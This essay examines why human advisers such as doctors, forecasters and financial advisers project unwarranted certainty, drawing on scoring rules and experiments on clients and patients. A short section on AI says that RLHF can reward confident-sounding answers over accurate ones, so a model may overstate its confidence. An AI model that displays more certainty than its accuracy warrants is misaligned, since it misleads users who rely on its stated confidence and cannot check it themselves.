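# Why human experts project certainty, and which remedies could work for AI

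## How an adviser can gain by sounding certain

Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and weather forecasters are paid for their judgment on matters they understand better than their clients do. Each judgment comes with some sign of how sure the adviser is, such as a percentage, a word like "probably" or a firm tone of voice. The confidence an adviser displays, called projected certainty, may differ from the confidence the adviser has. AI language models now give many of the same kinds of advice, with the same signs of confidence.

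Advisers can gain clients by sounding certain, because clients tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Some experiments suggest that clients prefer the more confident adviser when they have to choose. The habit is often sensible. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant, one of whom has heard good reports of one of the places. She recommends it with some conviction, her friend defers to her, and both eat better as a result. The paper contrasts her with a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years. The dealer may well know more about the car than the customer does, but wants a sale. Most professional advisers fall somewhere between the friend and the dealer, because they want the client to do well but also want the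 client's business.

### Belief, display and concealment

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation is almost certain to work, when operations of that kind fail one time in four. If the surgeon sincerely believes this, the overconfidence is in the belief. Another surgeon may know the failure rate but say the same thing because patients tend to leave surgeons who sound hesitant, in which case the overconfidence is in the display. A surgeon who nicks an artery, repairs it and never tells the patient is concealing a known error, and may have been candid about the odds beforehand. These problems call for different remedies. Better statistics might correct the first surgeon's belief but wouldn't change what the second tells patients, because the second already knows the failure rate.

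In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy divide the large literature on overconfidence as a belief into studies of whether people overestimate their own scores, overrate themselves against their peers, or are too certain that their beliefs are accurate. They call the last of these overprecision, and it bears most directly on advice. In a typical test, people answer a question such as "How long is the Nile?" with a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time. Overestimation can reverse, since people tend to underestimate how well they did on easy tasks. But changing how the question is asked makes overprecision larger or smaller without reversing it.

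Displayed confidence is harder to study because an outsider usually cannot see what an adviser privately thinks. *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) therefore compared people who had an audience with people who did not. In the first experiment, 216 online workers predicted whether each of ten stocks would end above or below a reference price, and gave a probability that each prediction was right. Some acted as advisers to a partner, who saw their stated confidence and decided whether to buy each prediction. Every purchase earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 raffle. The partner was actually an algorithm modelled on earlier participants' choices, and after the opening round it penalized advisers who had been confident and wrong. The advisers still stated more confidence than people who answered in private, even in the tenth round.

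Participants overall were 81% confident and 53% accurate. The advisers' average confidence was about 82%, so having an audience added only a little to the overconfidence people also showed in private. Neither group earned anything for accuracy, which makes the private answers a somewhat weak measure of belief. Van Zant's later experiments show the effect more directly. Advisers deliberately stated more confidence than they privately held when they knew that others would judge their competence and when looking competent was rewarded.

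Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, paid participants for accurate private beliefs. The 288 participants in Munich took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had finished in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, all participants privately estimated the chance that they had finished in the top two. The average should have been 50%, since two people in each group of four did. Participants who didn't expect to persuade anyone said 57.8%, and those who did said 62.0%. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, but a repeat with 400 people found a slightly larger one. In the interviews, most people claimed more than they had privately stated.

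Both papers find that people knowingly display more confidence than they have. They disagree about self-deception. Van Zant found no sign of it, while Schwardmann and van der Weele attributed about a third of their persuaders' overconfidence to it. If Schwardmann and van der Weele are right, rewarding people for displaying confidence can also make them feel more confident. Other people's displays of confidence may have the same effect. Birkbeck's *Confidence is contagious, scientists find* describes experiments with more than 200 volunteers in which people who worked beside a confident partner grew more confident in their own judgments, and remained so after the partner had gone.

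### Advice that the client cannot check

An adviser who is always certain and often wrong can keep customers because much advice is what economists call a credence good, meaning that the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that needs a small adjustment and gets a new engine. The owner can see afterwards that the car runs, but not that the adjustment would have been enough. A taxi passenger who doesn't know the city has the same difficulty judging the driver's choice of route. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm) lists medical and legal advice among the classic cases.

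There is some evidence that clients are worse off when they know less than their advisers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The comparison is suggestive at best, because doctors' families may also differ from other families in health and habits.

Statements of confidence are even harder to check than repairs. If a doctor says "I am 95% sure" and the patient recovers, the patient learns that the doctor was right but not whether 95% was the honest figure, because a doctor with a 70% chance of being right would also have been right most of the time. Checking the figure would take many cases, and a patient usually has only one.

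An adviser's statements about their own confidence are also what economists call cheap talk, meaning that making them does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when it is through the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. The employer has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding job that suits a less able one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can learn her ability by asking her. But if the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say "my ability is high" either way, and the employer will learn nothing from hearing it.

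An adviser who earns a fee only by sounding more certain than rivals is in the same position as Sally, the job applicant in Farrell and Rabin's example, when she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability. Farrell and Rabin also consider a milder case, in which Sally wants to seem somewhat abler than she is but does not want a job she cannot handle. Her vague statements can then still be informative, though exact ones cannot. Most professionals are probably closer to this milder case, since they have reputations and consciences. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

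### Calibration and the Brier score

Even if nobody can judge a single statement of confidence, people can judge a hundred of them together. An adviser is calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give 70% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise for other levels of confidence. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared stated probabilities with outcomes for 85 forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

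Calibration alone is not enough to make advice useful. Brier also printed ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster who had said "30%" on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier therefore proposed a score that rewards calibration and also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out, the penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On Brier's ten occasions the constant 30% earns a penalty of 0.21, and the forecasters' actual, varying forecasts earn about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain".)

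An adviser whose true chance of being right is 70% could say anything from "it's a coin toss" to "I'm nearly certain".

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

The expected penalty weights the penalty for each outcome by its probability. For the candid answer it is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and for the inflated answer it is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. The adviser cannot get below 0.21, which comes from real uncertainty about the question. The extra 0.0625 is the square of the 25-point exaggeration, and understating the figure by 25 points would add the same amount. This scoring rule is proper, meaning that advisers get the best expected score by reporting their true belief.

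Many natural-looking rules can pay forecasters more for reporting something other than what they believe. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a rule meant to reward accuracy pays a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happens. She thinks tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She can expect 0.54 if she reports those beliefs, but 0.70 if she says sun is certain.

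A proper scoring rule reliably favours honest probabilities only over many questions. Consider two advisers who give the same answer, one with 95% confidence and the other with 70%, when such answers are right 70% of the time. On any one question, the exaggerator has a seven in ten chance of getting the better score, because the higher number scores better whenever the answer is right. Over ten unrelated questions of the same difficulty, the exaggerator comes out ahead only about 15% of the time. Scoring therefore rewards candour reliably only if someone keeps a long record of each adviser's forecasts.

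An adviser can gain by sounding certain when clients have no track record to check and hire whoever sounds surer. Suppose two advisers each have a 70% chance of being right, but one says 70% and the other says 95%. The adviser who says 95% gets the fee, and the expected penalty of 0.2725 has no effect on that adviser because nobody computes it. A third adviser would then have an incentive to say 97%.

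Scoring forecasters can still reward exaggerated certainty if only the best score wins a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters competing for one prize, who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Real competitors reason this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results told interviewers that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking a winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy only if it involves some chance, and they propose a lottery in which a better score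 gives a forecaster a better chance of winning.

### The model and its developer

Scores and prizes shape AI systems too, though in a different way. Most language models first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that such comparisons help deal with the inconsistency of direct ratings. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will pick. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted approval, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), researchers first used the method in 2017 to train programs for Atari games and simulated robots, and applied it to large language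 models in 2022. The reward model measures approval, which matches accuracy only as far as the people choosing can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF can amplify those people's biases, and there is evidence that these include a preference for confident answers.

A model trained in this way earns no fee and has no career to protect, and its habits of speech come from training. The company that built it does have commercial interests, since it sells subscriptions, competes with other companies and faces lawsuits, and it decides which answers training will reward. A reform that works on one may not change the other, just as breaking a doctor's habit of sounding certain, perhaps learned at medical school, may not change how a hospital manages its budget and legal risks. The model's habits can be addressed by retraining it with a proper score,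 which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out can push a model to state a confidence equal to its chance of being right. Such a score would not oblige the developer to disclose a fault it had found. Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy without settling whether it has beliefs in the full sense.

### Four questions to ask of any adviser

We can examine an adviser's incentive to sound certain by asking who learns whether the advice was right and when, who suffers the consequences if it was wrong, what, if anything, changed the adviser's incentive, and what that change achieved. These questions apply to hospitals and software companies as well as to individual experts, and the answers can show that a reform achieved less than people hoped.

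In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example of a car mechanic, the customer learns at once whether the car runs, but may never learn whether it needed the new part, and pays for the part either way. If customers start asking to take the old part home, the mechanic can no longer charge for a replacement that never happened. But the mechanic can still cheat in the one remaining way, which is to replace sound parts for customers who cannot tell them from worn ones.

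## Experiments on whether clients choose the surer adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested whether clients reward advisers who exaggerate their certainty. They showed college students forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance of a rise for each of 24 fictional stocks. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the two advisers always leaned the same way and were both right about 18 of the 24 stocks, but one sounded surer. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%.

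Students in all three experiments tended to prefer the extreme adviser, who was overconfident, to the moderate one, who was reasonably well calibrated. About two thirds said they would rather hire the extreme adviser, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, a press release from Stone's university, Wake Forest.

By the Brier score, those students picked the worse forecaster. Suppose for simplicity that the moderate adviser said 75% every time and the extreme adviser said 90%. Their average penalties over the 24 stocks would be 0.1875 and 0.21. But the extreme adviser would score better on the 18 stocks that both got right, so a student who compared the advisers one stock at a time, without averaging, would have seen the extreme adviser win three times out of four. Sah and colleagues suspect that something like this happened. Price and Stone acknowledged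 that students may have liked the extreme adviser's forecasts because they separated good stocks from bad ones more sharply.

Price and Stone attributed the preference to the confidence heuristic. They proposed that people assume a surer adviser knows more and is right more often. In the second and third experiments, students thought the extreme adviser was more knowledgeable. In the third, they also thought the extreme adviser had been right about more stocks, although the two advisers had been right equally often. Students who held either opinion were more likely to prefer the extreme adviser.

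The students' mistake about the number of correct forecasts is more troubling than their preference for the surer adviser. Trusting a confident stranger who has no record can be sensible, but these students had seen the record and remembered the surer-sounding adviser's as better than it was. If clients generally do this, showing them an adviser's past forecasts will not be enough, and somebody will have to count the correct ones for them. But the students had little reason to keep count, because they made no forecasts of their own and do not seem to have earned anything for judging the advisers well.

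Price and Stone's advisers were fictional, so they could not respond to the students' preferences. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied real people trying to sell their advice. A press report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes an experiment of this kind by Moore. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Buyers could see each adviser's confidence but not the weight the adviser had guessed. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start.

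To test whether selling advice encourages exaggeration even without rivals, Radzevick and Moore ran one experiment in which advisers competed for customers and another in which each adviser already had a customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell. Those who had to compete exaggerated more. In a third study, some advisers were better than others, which might have let the good ones win customers through accuracy, but competition still increased overconfidence. Radzevick and Moore put much of the blame on the buyers, writing that customers who reward confidence without adequately penalizing errors are "getting what they paid for" (quoted in Van Zant).

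### When clients find out that the adviser was wrong

Research on courtroom witnesses suggests that people do penalize confident errors if they notice them. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake hurt a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure witness's. In one of its two experiments, described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also got a detail wrong, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible unless the transcript contained the error, in which case they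 found the unsure witness more credible.

This experiment was small, with only about a dozen students for each version, but a larger one with 103 people had the same result. They judged two witnesses, one confident and one unsure, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure one more credible, even though neither mistake was about the accident.

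Sah and colleagues call the idea behind these results the calibration hypothesis. People presume that a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy until the speaker is confident and wrong. A witness who said "I'm not certain" before making a mistake had at least given some warning. From later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility depends on whether speakers were justified in believing what they said.

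*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) tests that conclusion in cases where a speaker's accuracy doesn't match the strength of their evidence. It gives the examples of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin, and another who confidently identifies the right passenger without having seen the person's face. In the experiments, confident speakers who were wrong regained people's trust if their evidence had been strong, and those who were right lost trust if it had been weak. Judging advice this way requires knowing what evidence the speaker had, and a client often doesn't.

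People who read a transcript will almost always notice a witness's error, but a client may have to look for an adviser's, so Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could learn whether their adviser was right. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, dividing 100% among fourteen ten-pound bands according to how likely each seemed. An adviser then named one band and gave a confidence figure, and participants could revise their estimates. Accurate estimates earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, under a rule similar to the Brier score.

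The advisers were fictional. The confident ones were 95% sure on average, and the unsure ones were 30% sure. The accurate advisers were right about all five photographs, and the inaccurate ones were wrong about all five, by at least two bands each.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. They later rated their adviser's credibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Among accurate advisers, the confident one scored 4.00 and the unsure one 3.67. Among inaccurate advisers, the unsure one scored higher, at 2.84 compared with 2.23. Confidence had no significant effect on how far people moved their own estimates towards the advice. On average, they moved 84% of the way if the adviser had been accurate, and 54% even if the adviser had just been wrong five times in a row.

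The second study, with 377 people, compared free feedback on the adviser's accuracy with no feedback and with feedback that cost one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice on average, where 100% means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

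The difference between the advisers was statistically significant without feedback and with costly feedback, but not with free feedback. People who got no feedback also rated the confident adviser as more credible, by 3.54 to 3.20. Their ratings were somewhat cautious, since people with free feedback gave 4.41 to confident advisers who had visibly been right. But they acted less cautiously, following an unproven confident adviser about as far as others followed a proven one.

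People with a confident adviser were also less likely to check. Among those who could pay for feedback, 53% of the people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of the people with a confident one. Those who never bought any moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards an unsure one. Those who did buy treated the two alike. (People chose for themselves whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.)

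Skipping the feedback may have been reasonable. Each photograph could earn at most two tickets, feedback cost one, and it arrived after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. A patient deciding whether to look up a surgeon's results faces a similar calculation, and may need only one operation. The worrying result is that an adviser's confidence discouraged clients from checking as much when the adviser was inaccurate as when the adviser was accurate.

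These results seem to contradict Price and Stone, whose students could see how the stocks had done and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including the lack of incentives in the earlier experiments. I would put most weight on their suggestion that Price and Stone's adviser was not overconfident enough for the students to notice.

 

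Clients don't need statistics to spot the overconfidence of an adviser who claims to be 95% sure and is wrong five times in a row. An adviser whose 95% confidence was justified would do that in about one of every three million runs of five. An adviser who claims to be 90% sure and is right three quarters of the time is much harder to catch, and is probably more typical of overconfident professionals.

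Even people who notice an adviser's overconfidence may not fully correct for it. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants discounted overconfident advisers, but much less than they should have. They also paid too little attention to how an adviser's confidence varied from one question to the next, although that variation was highly predictive.

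### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can admit uncertainty by saying "I'm not sure who will win" or by saying that the home team has a 57% chance of winning. Only the first casts doubt on the adviser. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished between these in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. In most of the studies they then rated the advice, and in some they chose between two advisers.

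As in earlier research, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not mark advisers down for uncertainty about the event itself, and they rated such advice at least as highly as certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* gives examples such as a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs would win, or a prediction that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points. When participants had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice. In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found in all but one of their studies that people followed an estimate at least as much when it came with a range.

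This is compatible with Price and Stone's finding that students preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities. Both of their advisers gave probabilities, whereas Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions about uncertain events. A client could, without contradiction, prefer "80%" to "65%" and also prefer either of them to "the Cubs will win". So advisers can give honest odds without losing clients, as long as they sound sure of the odds, but they may still gain by stating a higher probability than they believe. Doctors face much the same choice of words when they tell patients that a diagnosis is uncertain.

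Clients also differ in how they interpret a very confident forecast. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. People who did poorly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident advisers as more expert. This difference disappeared in a situation where high certainty seemed reasonable. The pattern held for financial advice, product performance and sports.

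Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people with a greater "need for cognition", meaning roughly that they enjoy thinking hard, liked the extreme adviser more. People who enjoy thinking hard are not necessarily good at catching their own mistakes, which may explain the difference. Still, we should not expect educated clients to solve the problem by themselves.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied across predictions. An adviser could gain by being less confident on average but varying that confidence more. This is encouraging because an adviser who is sure about some questions and doubtful about others gives clients useful information, unlike a forecaster who says "30%" every day. But an adviser who knew about this result could also vary the numbers just to seem expert.

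### Advisers who exaggerate when it loses them clients

Clients' preferences do not seem to be the whole cause of overconfident advice, because advisers in Van Zant's stock-picking experiment did not become more cautious once clients began to punish overconfidence. The confidence gap between advisers and people who answered in private was about a third of a standard deviation, and it was about as large in the last round.

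The simulated client's preferences were based on the choices of 101 real participants. In the first round, each additional percentage point of confidence raised an adviser's odds of being hired by 5%. In later rounds, confidence mattered only if the adviser had just been wrong, in which case each additional point lowered the odds by 5%. Lowering confidence from the average of about 82% to about 68% would have raised an adviser's chance of being hired in the next round by 11%. Few advisers seem to have realized this. People who answered in private became less confident after a mistake, while advisers did not, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

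Advisers could not easily detect the punishment, however, because the client's decisions depended a good deal on chance and advisers had won only about three of the nine rounds before the last. Only 16 advisers saw a strong link between their overconfidence and the client's refusals, too few to show whether a clear penalty would have changed their behaviour. Van Zant accepts that advisers might learn from more feedback, or from clients who told them plainly why they had lost the work. Real clients rarely do this, and are more likely to say that they can't afford the fee.

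Changing how advisers were paid had a larger effect. In an experiment with 220 online workers, Van Zant paid some advisers each time a client chose their advice and gave the others the same chance of a bonus whether or not they were chosen. The advisers whose pay depended on being chosen were 0.70 standard deviations more overconfident. The others stated no more confidence than they later reported in private, when honest answers earned the best rewards. This counts against the idea that advisers exaggerate mainly to be helpful, because advisers who want to help should exaggerate however they are paid.

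The wording of the question also affected overconfidence. Among 362 workers, those who filled in the chance "that I can accurately tell you" where a stock would go were 0.46 standard deviations more overconfident than those who filled in the chance that the stock would go there, although both groups were estimating the same probability. Van Zant advises clients to ask "How likely is this to happen?" instead of "How confident are you?". This is easy to try, and it fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that clients don't mind hearing odds.

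Van Zant also surveyed 94 people who give advice for a living, in fields such as law, finance and consulting. Each described one occasion when convincing somebody of their expertise mattered for their business or career, and one when it did not. They admitted to conveying more confidence than they knew was justified on 37% of the occasions when it mattered and 16% of the others. The true figures may well be higher because people were reporting their own embarrassing conduct, even though Van Zant rewarded truthful answers with larger donations to charity.

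Clients may still be partly responsible. Van Zant points out that advisers may have learned to exaggerate over a lifetime of dealing with people who rewarded it, and that ten rounds with a stricter client would not undo this. Clients' preferences could then have created the habit even if they don't sustain it from day to day. This matters for efforts to change advisers' behaviour, because better-informed clients might take years to have an effect that a change in pay could have at once.

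### When overconfidence pays, and what the laboratory leaves out

Overconfidence helps advisers most when clients choose between them before seeing any results, and when checking the results later is slow or expensive. It is less risky for the adviser if the exaggeration is modest and the adviser is usually right. It stops improving clients' opinion of the adviser when errors are frequent and obvious.

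Pulford and colleagues expect the confidence heuristic to matter most in questions of judgment, where people find it hard to put their reasons into words. A fund manager who has a good feeling about a company, for example, has little to offer except conviction. When a question has a demonstrable answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others by argument without sounding sure, as a tax adviser might by pointing to the rule that allows a deduction.

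Clients also need spare attention to notice when an adviser's confidence is misplaced. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Adults who could concentrate later believed the witness who had been unsure about her mistake. Adults who were given an extra mental task believed the witness who was always confident, and so did children of five and six. People often seek advice when they are ill, in debt or in legal trouble, which makes it hard to concentrate.

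How much clients lose by following the surer adviser depends on how closely confidence tracks accuracy, which researchers disagree about. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, call the relation weak to nonexistent. Van Zant cites studies in which more confident advisers tended to be more accurate, and warns clients against ignoring confidence altogether. The relation probably varies by topic. Participants in Van Zant's first experiment did little better than chance, so they had hardly any knowledge for their confidence to reflect.

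Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers playing for small prizes. More than 90% of Sah and colleagues' participants were students. They received written advice from somebody they never met, so tone of voice and posture played no part. Sah and colleagues cite one face-to-face study in which written statements of confidence still had the most influence, but also warn that the effects may differ between cultures.

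It is hard to say whether laboratory tasks make overconfidence look more or less profitable than it is. Participants who got feedback got it within moments, whereas a pension adviser's client may wait thirty years for it, so confident errors are easier to punish in the laboratory. But unlike the participants, real clients can ask friends for recommendations or get a second opinion.

Real clients also follow advisers for reasons unrelated to confidence. In five studies with 1,599 participants, Haran and Weisel found that people were more willing to take advice from somebody who had shown trust in them. In most of these studies, the adviser had shown trust by handing over money in a game and relying on the participant to return a fair share. Participants could not tell from this how well the adviser would answer the questions that followed, but they still relied more on the trusting adviser,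 even when the advice was poor.

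## Doctors telling patients that a diagnosis is uncertain

At least 37% of patients leave US emergency departments without a diagnosis that explains their symptoms, according to *Simulation-based mastery learning compared to standard education for discussing diagnostic uncertainty* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020). Tests may rule out a heart attack, for example, without showing what caused the chest pain. The doctor can then admit not knowing, or can offer a plausible guess, such as a strained muscle, that most patients could not tell from a diagnosis.

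### Why doctors hide their doubts

Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave four written cases to 36 doctors from five British hospitals. The doctors told an interviewer exactly what they would tell a typical patient and then explained their choice of words. The researchers had not told them that the study was about uncertainty, to avoid prompting them.

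In one hypothetical case, a man had had stomach pain and diarrhoea for three years, and all his tests were normal. The doctors were to assume that they thought irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely cause, though no test can confirm it and there was still a very small chance of bowel cancer. Half of the doctors still presented irritable bowel syndrome as a firm diagnosis. The table shows how many admitted particular doubts in each case.

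| Case | What the doctor could have admitted | Doctors who did, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach pain and diarrhoea | The diagnosis might be wrong | 1 |
| Anaemia | Cancer is a possible cause | 15 |
| Chest pain | The cause is unknown | 13 |
| Severe headache | The cause is unknown | 9 |
| Severe headache | The brain scan can miss a bleed | 1 |

In the chest pain and headache cases, about as many doctors suggested a harmless cause, such as migraine, as admitted they could not explain the pain. Those who suggested a harmless cause had read in writing that the diagnosis was uncertain, so they resemble the surgeon who knows the failure rate and doesn't mention it.

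Most of the doctors thought that naming an unlikely but serious illness would frighten patients needlessly. Some worried about overloading patients with jargon or prompting them to demand unnecessary tests. Others were afraid of seeming incompetent. One saw no point in telling a patient that a scan might have missed something, saying, "You need to be confident, and that confidence goes on to your patients."

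Doctors who shared their doubts often had the same aims as those who did not. They said that patients already worry about cancer and look up their symptoms online, so a doctor who names cancer and explains why it is unlikely may calm them. One added that a patient who later turned out to have cancer would at least know the doctor had considered it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how patients react, which researchers can test.

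Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, blamed much of doctors' silence about uncertainty on professional custom. In *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984), he argued that doctors had long expected patients to trust them without much conversation, and that they acknowledged medicine's uncertainty in theory but disregarded it when advising patients. Katz thought disregarding it also spared doctors some discomfort, which would make the habit hard to break by appealing to patients' rights alone.

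Customs about what doctors tell patients can change. THIS Institute, a health research centre at Cambridge, notes that fifty years ago doctors commonly did not tell patients that they had terminal cancer. But medical training may still favour certainty. Most of the 36 British doctors had no formal teaching in how to discuss an uncertain diagnosis, and several said that medical school had emphasized certainty.

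The strongest argument for doctors sounding certain is that reassurance helps patients recover. If it does, admitting uncertainty could slow a patient's recovery. The main experiments on patients' reactions cannot settle this, because they measured satisfaction, trust and worry, not recovery.

### Doubts that doctors do not have

Some doctors who sound sure do feel sure. *Bold and Wrong*, published by CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes an experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2013) in which 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed two easier and two harder cases online. They received each patient's history first, then the examination and test results, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 at each stage.

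The doctors diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly but only 6% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell much less, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read 6.4 as a 64% chance of being right, a doctor who gave that figure for every harder case would average a Brier penalty of about 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving each diagnosis a 50% chance.

These doctors were answering researchers and had no patient to reassure, so their ratings probably reflect what they believed. The harder cases were presumably much harder than most cases an internist sees, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary practice. But it mattered even in the experiment, where more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests.

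Teaching doctors to say "I'm not sure" will not help when they feel sure. They would first need to learn how often their earlier diagnoses turned out to be wrong. Emergency doctors may rarely find out, because patients who don't get better can go to another hospital or their family doctor.

### How patients react

In 1988, researchers at the University of Rochester reported an experiment with 304 patients who were waiting for appointments at a hospital clinic. Each patient watched one of five randomly assigned videotapes in which someone with a heart murmur asked a doctor about taking antibiotics as a precaution. In two tapes, the doctor showed no doubt and prescribed the antibiotics. In the other three, the doctor admitted uncertainty, then prescribed them anyway, looked in a reference book first, or checked a computer first.

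Patients were most satisfied with the doctors who showed no doubt. They were least satisfied with the doctor who admitted doubt and then ignored it, and with the one who opened a book. Patients were less satisfied the more uncertain a doctor seemed to them (correlation of −0.47).

These results support doctors who fear that patients will respect them less for being candid. But the doubt in the videotapes was about treatment, not diagnosis, and the doctor could resolve it by looking something up. A patient might reasonably think the doctor should already have known the answer. Patients also had good reason to dislike a doctor who said he was uncertain and then prescribed the drug without finding out.

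Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, asked 71 parents to read one of three accounts of a doctor discussing a child's stomach pain. In one, the doctor was "not sure" of the diagnosis. In another, the doctor listed several illnesses that could be causing the pain, and in the third, the doctor talked about what was "most likely". Parents who read "not sure" thought the doctor less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. Parents responded about equally well to the other two accounts.

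The experiment had only about 24 parents for each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between those two wordings. It suggests that parents respond better to some ways of expressing doubt than to others. But it had no version in which the doctor was certain, so it doesn't show whether they respond as well to any of them as to confidence.

Results from real appointments are more favourable. Gordon and colleagues (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, taped 216 patients' visits to 43 doctors at a general medicine clinic. The doctors voiced uncertainty in 71% of the visits, and patients were more satisfied when doctors voiced more of it. But doctors who voiced more uncertainty also gave more information, spoke more positively and did more to involve the patient, and the link with satisfaction was not independent of these habits.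 Doctors also voiced more uncertainty to patients who were better educated, wanted more information or asked more questions, and these patients may have liked the candour because they had sought it.

*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies and found mixed reactions. In one of them, Epstein and colleagues recorded 100 doctors talking to actors who posed as patients, and surveyed 4,746 real patients. Doctors who said things like "I don't know" did not get lower ratings for trust or knowledge. But when Ogden and colleagues gave matching questionnaires to 66 British family doctors and 550 of their patients, the patients associated such statements with less confidence in the doctor, and minded them more than the doctors did. They were more tolerant of a doctor who looked for information, unlike the Rochester patients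 who watched a doctor open a book.

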